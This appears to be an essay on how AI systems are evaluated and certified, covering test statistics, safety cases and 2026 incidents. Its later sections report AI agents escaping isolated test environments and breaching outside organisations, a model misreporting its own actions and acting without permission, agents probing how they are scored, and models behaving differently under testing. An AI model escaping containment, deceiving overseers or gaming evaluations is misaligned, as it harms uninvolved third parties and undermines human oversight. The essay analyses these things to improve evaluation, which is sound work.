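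The trials must resemble real use and be independent. If an evaluator makes 30,000 questions by rewording 300, and the system always treats reworded versions alike, she has run only 300 independent trials. If the office's model fails in 1 in 100 applications from homeless people, and they make up 1 per cent of applicants, this adds 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate. A test that leaves them out will not detect these failures. Even if it includes them in proportion, 30,000 trials will contain about 300 of their applications, enough to support a limit of only 1 in 100 for that group.

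This method can't establish very low failure rates in practice. To support a claim that its system meets the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours, a carmaker would need three billion hours of driving without a failure. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take about eight years to reach that total.

### A certificate in two stages

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose separating the value judgement from the testing. A public authority, after open deliberation, sets the highest failure rate it will tolerate, δ, and the range of conditions the system must handle, ε. Engineers then estimate an upper bound on the failure rate under those conditions, and the system gets a certificate only if the bound is no higher than δ.

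This would improve on much current practice because the developer couldn't choose a convenient limit after seeing the results, and anyone could repeat the test using the published limit. Levy and Perl recognise that engineering can't supply δ, and that the certificate is only as meaningful as the process used to set δ. How a society might set such a limit is a separate problem.

Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. The engineers take pictures in which the system has correctly detected a pedestrian. They make slightly altered copies, for instance by simulating glare or a scratched lens, and record how strongly the system favours its top-ranked wrong answer for each copy. They then fit a bell curve to these figures and use it to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. On networks small enough for the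 true probabilities to be calculated exactly, the estimates were within 1 per cent of them.

An error of 1 per cent is far too large to confirm a rate of one in a billion, unless the error shrinks along with the rate. To allow for having tested only a sample of pictures, the engineers would use Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that would require about two billion billion pictures at 99 per cent confidence, even if the system made no errors on them. Levy and Perl admit that the formula is very conservative. The method also gives a failure rate per picture, while the limit is per hour, so the engineers would have to assume how many pictures an hour contain a pedestrian and how many errors in a row would stop the car from braking.

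The two stages are also hard to keep separate. Levy and Perl want developers to help the authority set ε, because developers know what the system will encounter. If the figures don't fit a bell curve, the engineers may narrow ε until they do. For language models, Levy and Perl suggest replacing random typing errors with changes of wording, because the statistical method then usually works. But people will still make typing errors. The authority would have to approve any such change, because otherwise the engineers would be deciding which users the certificate protects.

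The definition of failure matters as much as the rate. The braking test, as Levy and Perl describe it, counts a failure only when the system stops recognising a pedestrian. A system that detected a pedestrian in every picture would pass, although it would brake constantly and other cars might run into it. The test also starts from pictures that the system got right, so it leaves out pedestrians whom the system misses in clear conditions.

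Finally, the proposal weights each condition by how common it is. Suppose δ is 1 in 10,000, fog makes up 1 per cent of driving, and the system never fails in clear weather. It could then fail 1 time in 100 in fog and still pass, and people who live in foggy places would bear all the risk. Levy and Perl exclude fairness from the certificate. An authority could instead set a limit for each condition or group, but it would first need to know what the engineers can measure. The process would then have to alternate between the two stages, with the authority approving each change in public.

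### The model, its users and everyone else

Passing a test doesn't by itself show what a model will do in use. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) recommends evaluating at three levels. For misinformation, evaluators would first test how often the model produces false statements. They would then study whether users come to believe them, which may depend on how clearly the product labels its output. Finally, they would look for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in news.

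Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed the evaluations they could find up to October 2023. Most tested only the model, and few covered users or wider effects. Even common topics had gaps. Of 83 evaluations of how AI represents social groups, 17 per cent dealt with bias about occupations and two genders.

A recent example at the level of the model is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in autumn 2026. According to a *Wall Street Journal* interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes acted without asking the user's permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. The tests showed that the model had got worse in these ways, but OpenAI still had to decide how much decline was acceptable.

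Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check evaluated the system in real use, and NHS Blood and Transplant's review of seven and a half years of liver offers examined wider effects. Such studies can find problems that testing a model alone would miss, but they are slow and expensive. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of users who hold a dangerous false belief from 2 to 2.5 per cent. Among ten million users, that would be 50,000 more people. With the usual statistical settings (5 per cent significance and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect), a controlled trial would need about 28,000 participants, which would cost £280,000 at £10 each.

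Wider effects take longer still, and researchers can rarely compare a country with a similar one that lacks the technology. A model may also be out of date before a study ends. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra soon after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled it when GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

Evaluators don't have to run every kind of study on every model. They could test each new model, repeat the user studies when its behaviour changes noticeably, and track wider effects across a family of products. Someone would have to pay for the long studies, which benefit the public more than they benefit any one company.

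### When the test itself does harm

Several evaluations in 2026 affected outside organisations. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

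One reading is that the whole system was at fault. The agents were working on hacking tasks, and their surroundings failed to contain them. OpenAI's repairs suggest where it saw weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company strengthened isolation, tightened network restrictions, removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges in its research systems. It also extended monitoring to more of its models' activity. Staff must now pause the activity behind a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing it covers.

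The other reading is that the models tended to go beyond their task. A gap in the defences doesn't make an agent use it, and hundreds of agents joined the attack. The results for GPT-6.1 Astra also show that one model can exceed its permissions more often than another. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI accepts that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone, and describes stronger containment and stricter requirements for the models' behaviour.

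Engineers could help separate the two explanations by running an older and a newer model in both a weak and a repaired copy of the environment, with simulated organisations as the only targets. If both models left the weak copy equally often and the repaired copy almost never, the environment would be the main problem. If the newer model left much more often in both copies, its own tendencies or abilities would matter more.

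Both explanations can be true at once. If a model tries to leave in 10 per cent of runs, and the defences fail against 5 per cent of attempts, it gets out in 0.5 per cent of runs. Halving either figure halves the risk. Engineers can find out which is easier to halve, but neither explanation settles how much risk a company testing its model's abilities may impose on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

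The attack also raises the question of whether the evaluation's scores are valid. To METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them. If agents can find this out, a high score may partly measure how well they exploit the scoring.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Some industries require a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The main claim rests on narrower ones, and each of those rests on tests or analysis. A case for training a new AI model might make three narrower claims:

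- The model rarely tries to act outside its task, as tests of its behaviour show.
- The environment would usually contain it if it did, as staged attempts to break out show.
- Staff would usually notice an escape in time to prevent harm, as drills show.

Setting out the argument like this helps critics find its weak points. Suppose the model tries to leave in 1 run in 100, the environment fails against 1 attempt in 100, and staff miss 1 escape in 10. If these failures are independent, a harmful escape should happen once in 100,000 runs. But a model clever enough to get out may also be good at avoiding notice, so the true rate could be much higher.

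Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that the training is *acceptably* safe. A company that did 10,000 such training runs a year would expect one harmful escape every ten years. Deciding whether that rate is acceptable requires a criterion from outside the evidence, such as a limit set by a regulator.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning (training by reward) on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants.

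Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's training safety guidelines in more detail. Someone outside the team that wrote the case must write a dissenting report, and the team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training. Training also pauses automatically if staff don't respond to an urgent alert in time.

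A veto gives the most cautious reviewer control. If three reviewers would tolerate risks of up to 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the third would block a run with a risk of 1 in 2,000. A majority vote would approve that run, so a veto protects outsiders better. But the reviewers all work for the company, and the people who might suffer from an escape have no veto. A regulator could set the limit and leave the reviewers to judge whether a case meets it.

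### Checking a test against what happens next

A test is useful for deciding whether to release a system only if its results predict what happens afterwards. Evaluators could check this by publishing forecasts before release. If they predict one serious failure in 10,000 uses, the first million uses should produce about 100. If there are 110, the forecast was fairly accurate, but if there are 400, the test missed something important. Evaluators should make a separate forecast for each group that the system affects, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. Smart Check's pilot contradicted its earlier tests, so forecasts based on those tests would have been wrong.

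Evaluators also need to know whether a model behaves differently when it can tell someone is testing it. According to Bu, OpenAI's guidelines require staff to track this. Evaluators could compare how the model behaves in obvious tests and in tests that closely imitate ordinary work. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the obvious tests, however many trials they included.

Another difficulty is that companies normally release only the systems that pass. OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will find out whether its poor results would have led to harm. For less dangerous systems, such as the benefits model, an office could let a rejected version make recommendations that staff never see, and later compare them with what investigators found. If the rejected versions do as well as the approved ones, the test is keeping out good systems.

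These comparisons would show whether a test predicts failures. To learn whether it also predicts acceptable use, evaluators would have to ask applicants, caseworkers and taxpayers before the launch which results would make them want the system withdrawn. A year later, they could show each group the actual results and ask whether it still wanted to keep the system. If the groups wanted to keep the systems that had scored high and stop those that had scored low, the director would have good reason to rely on the next score.
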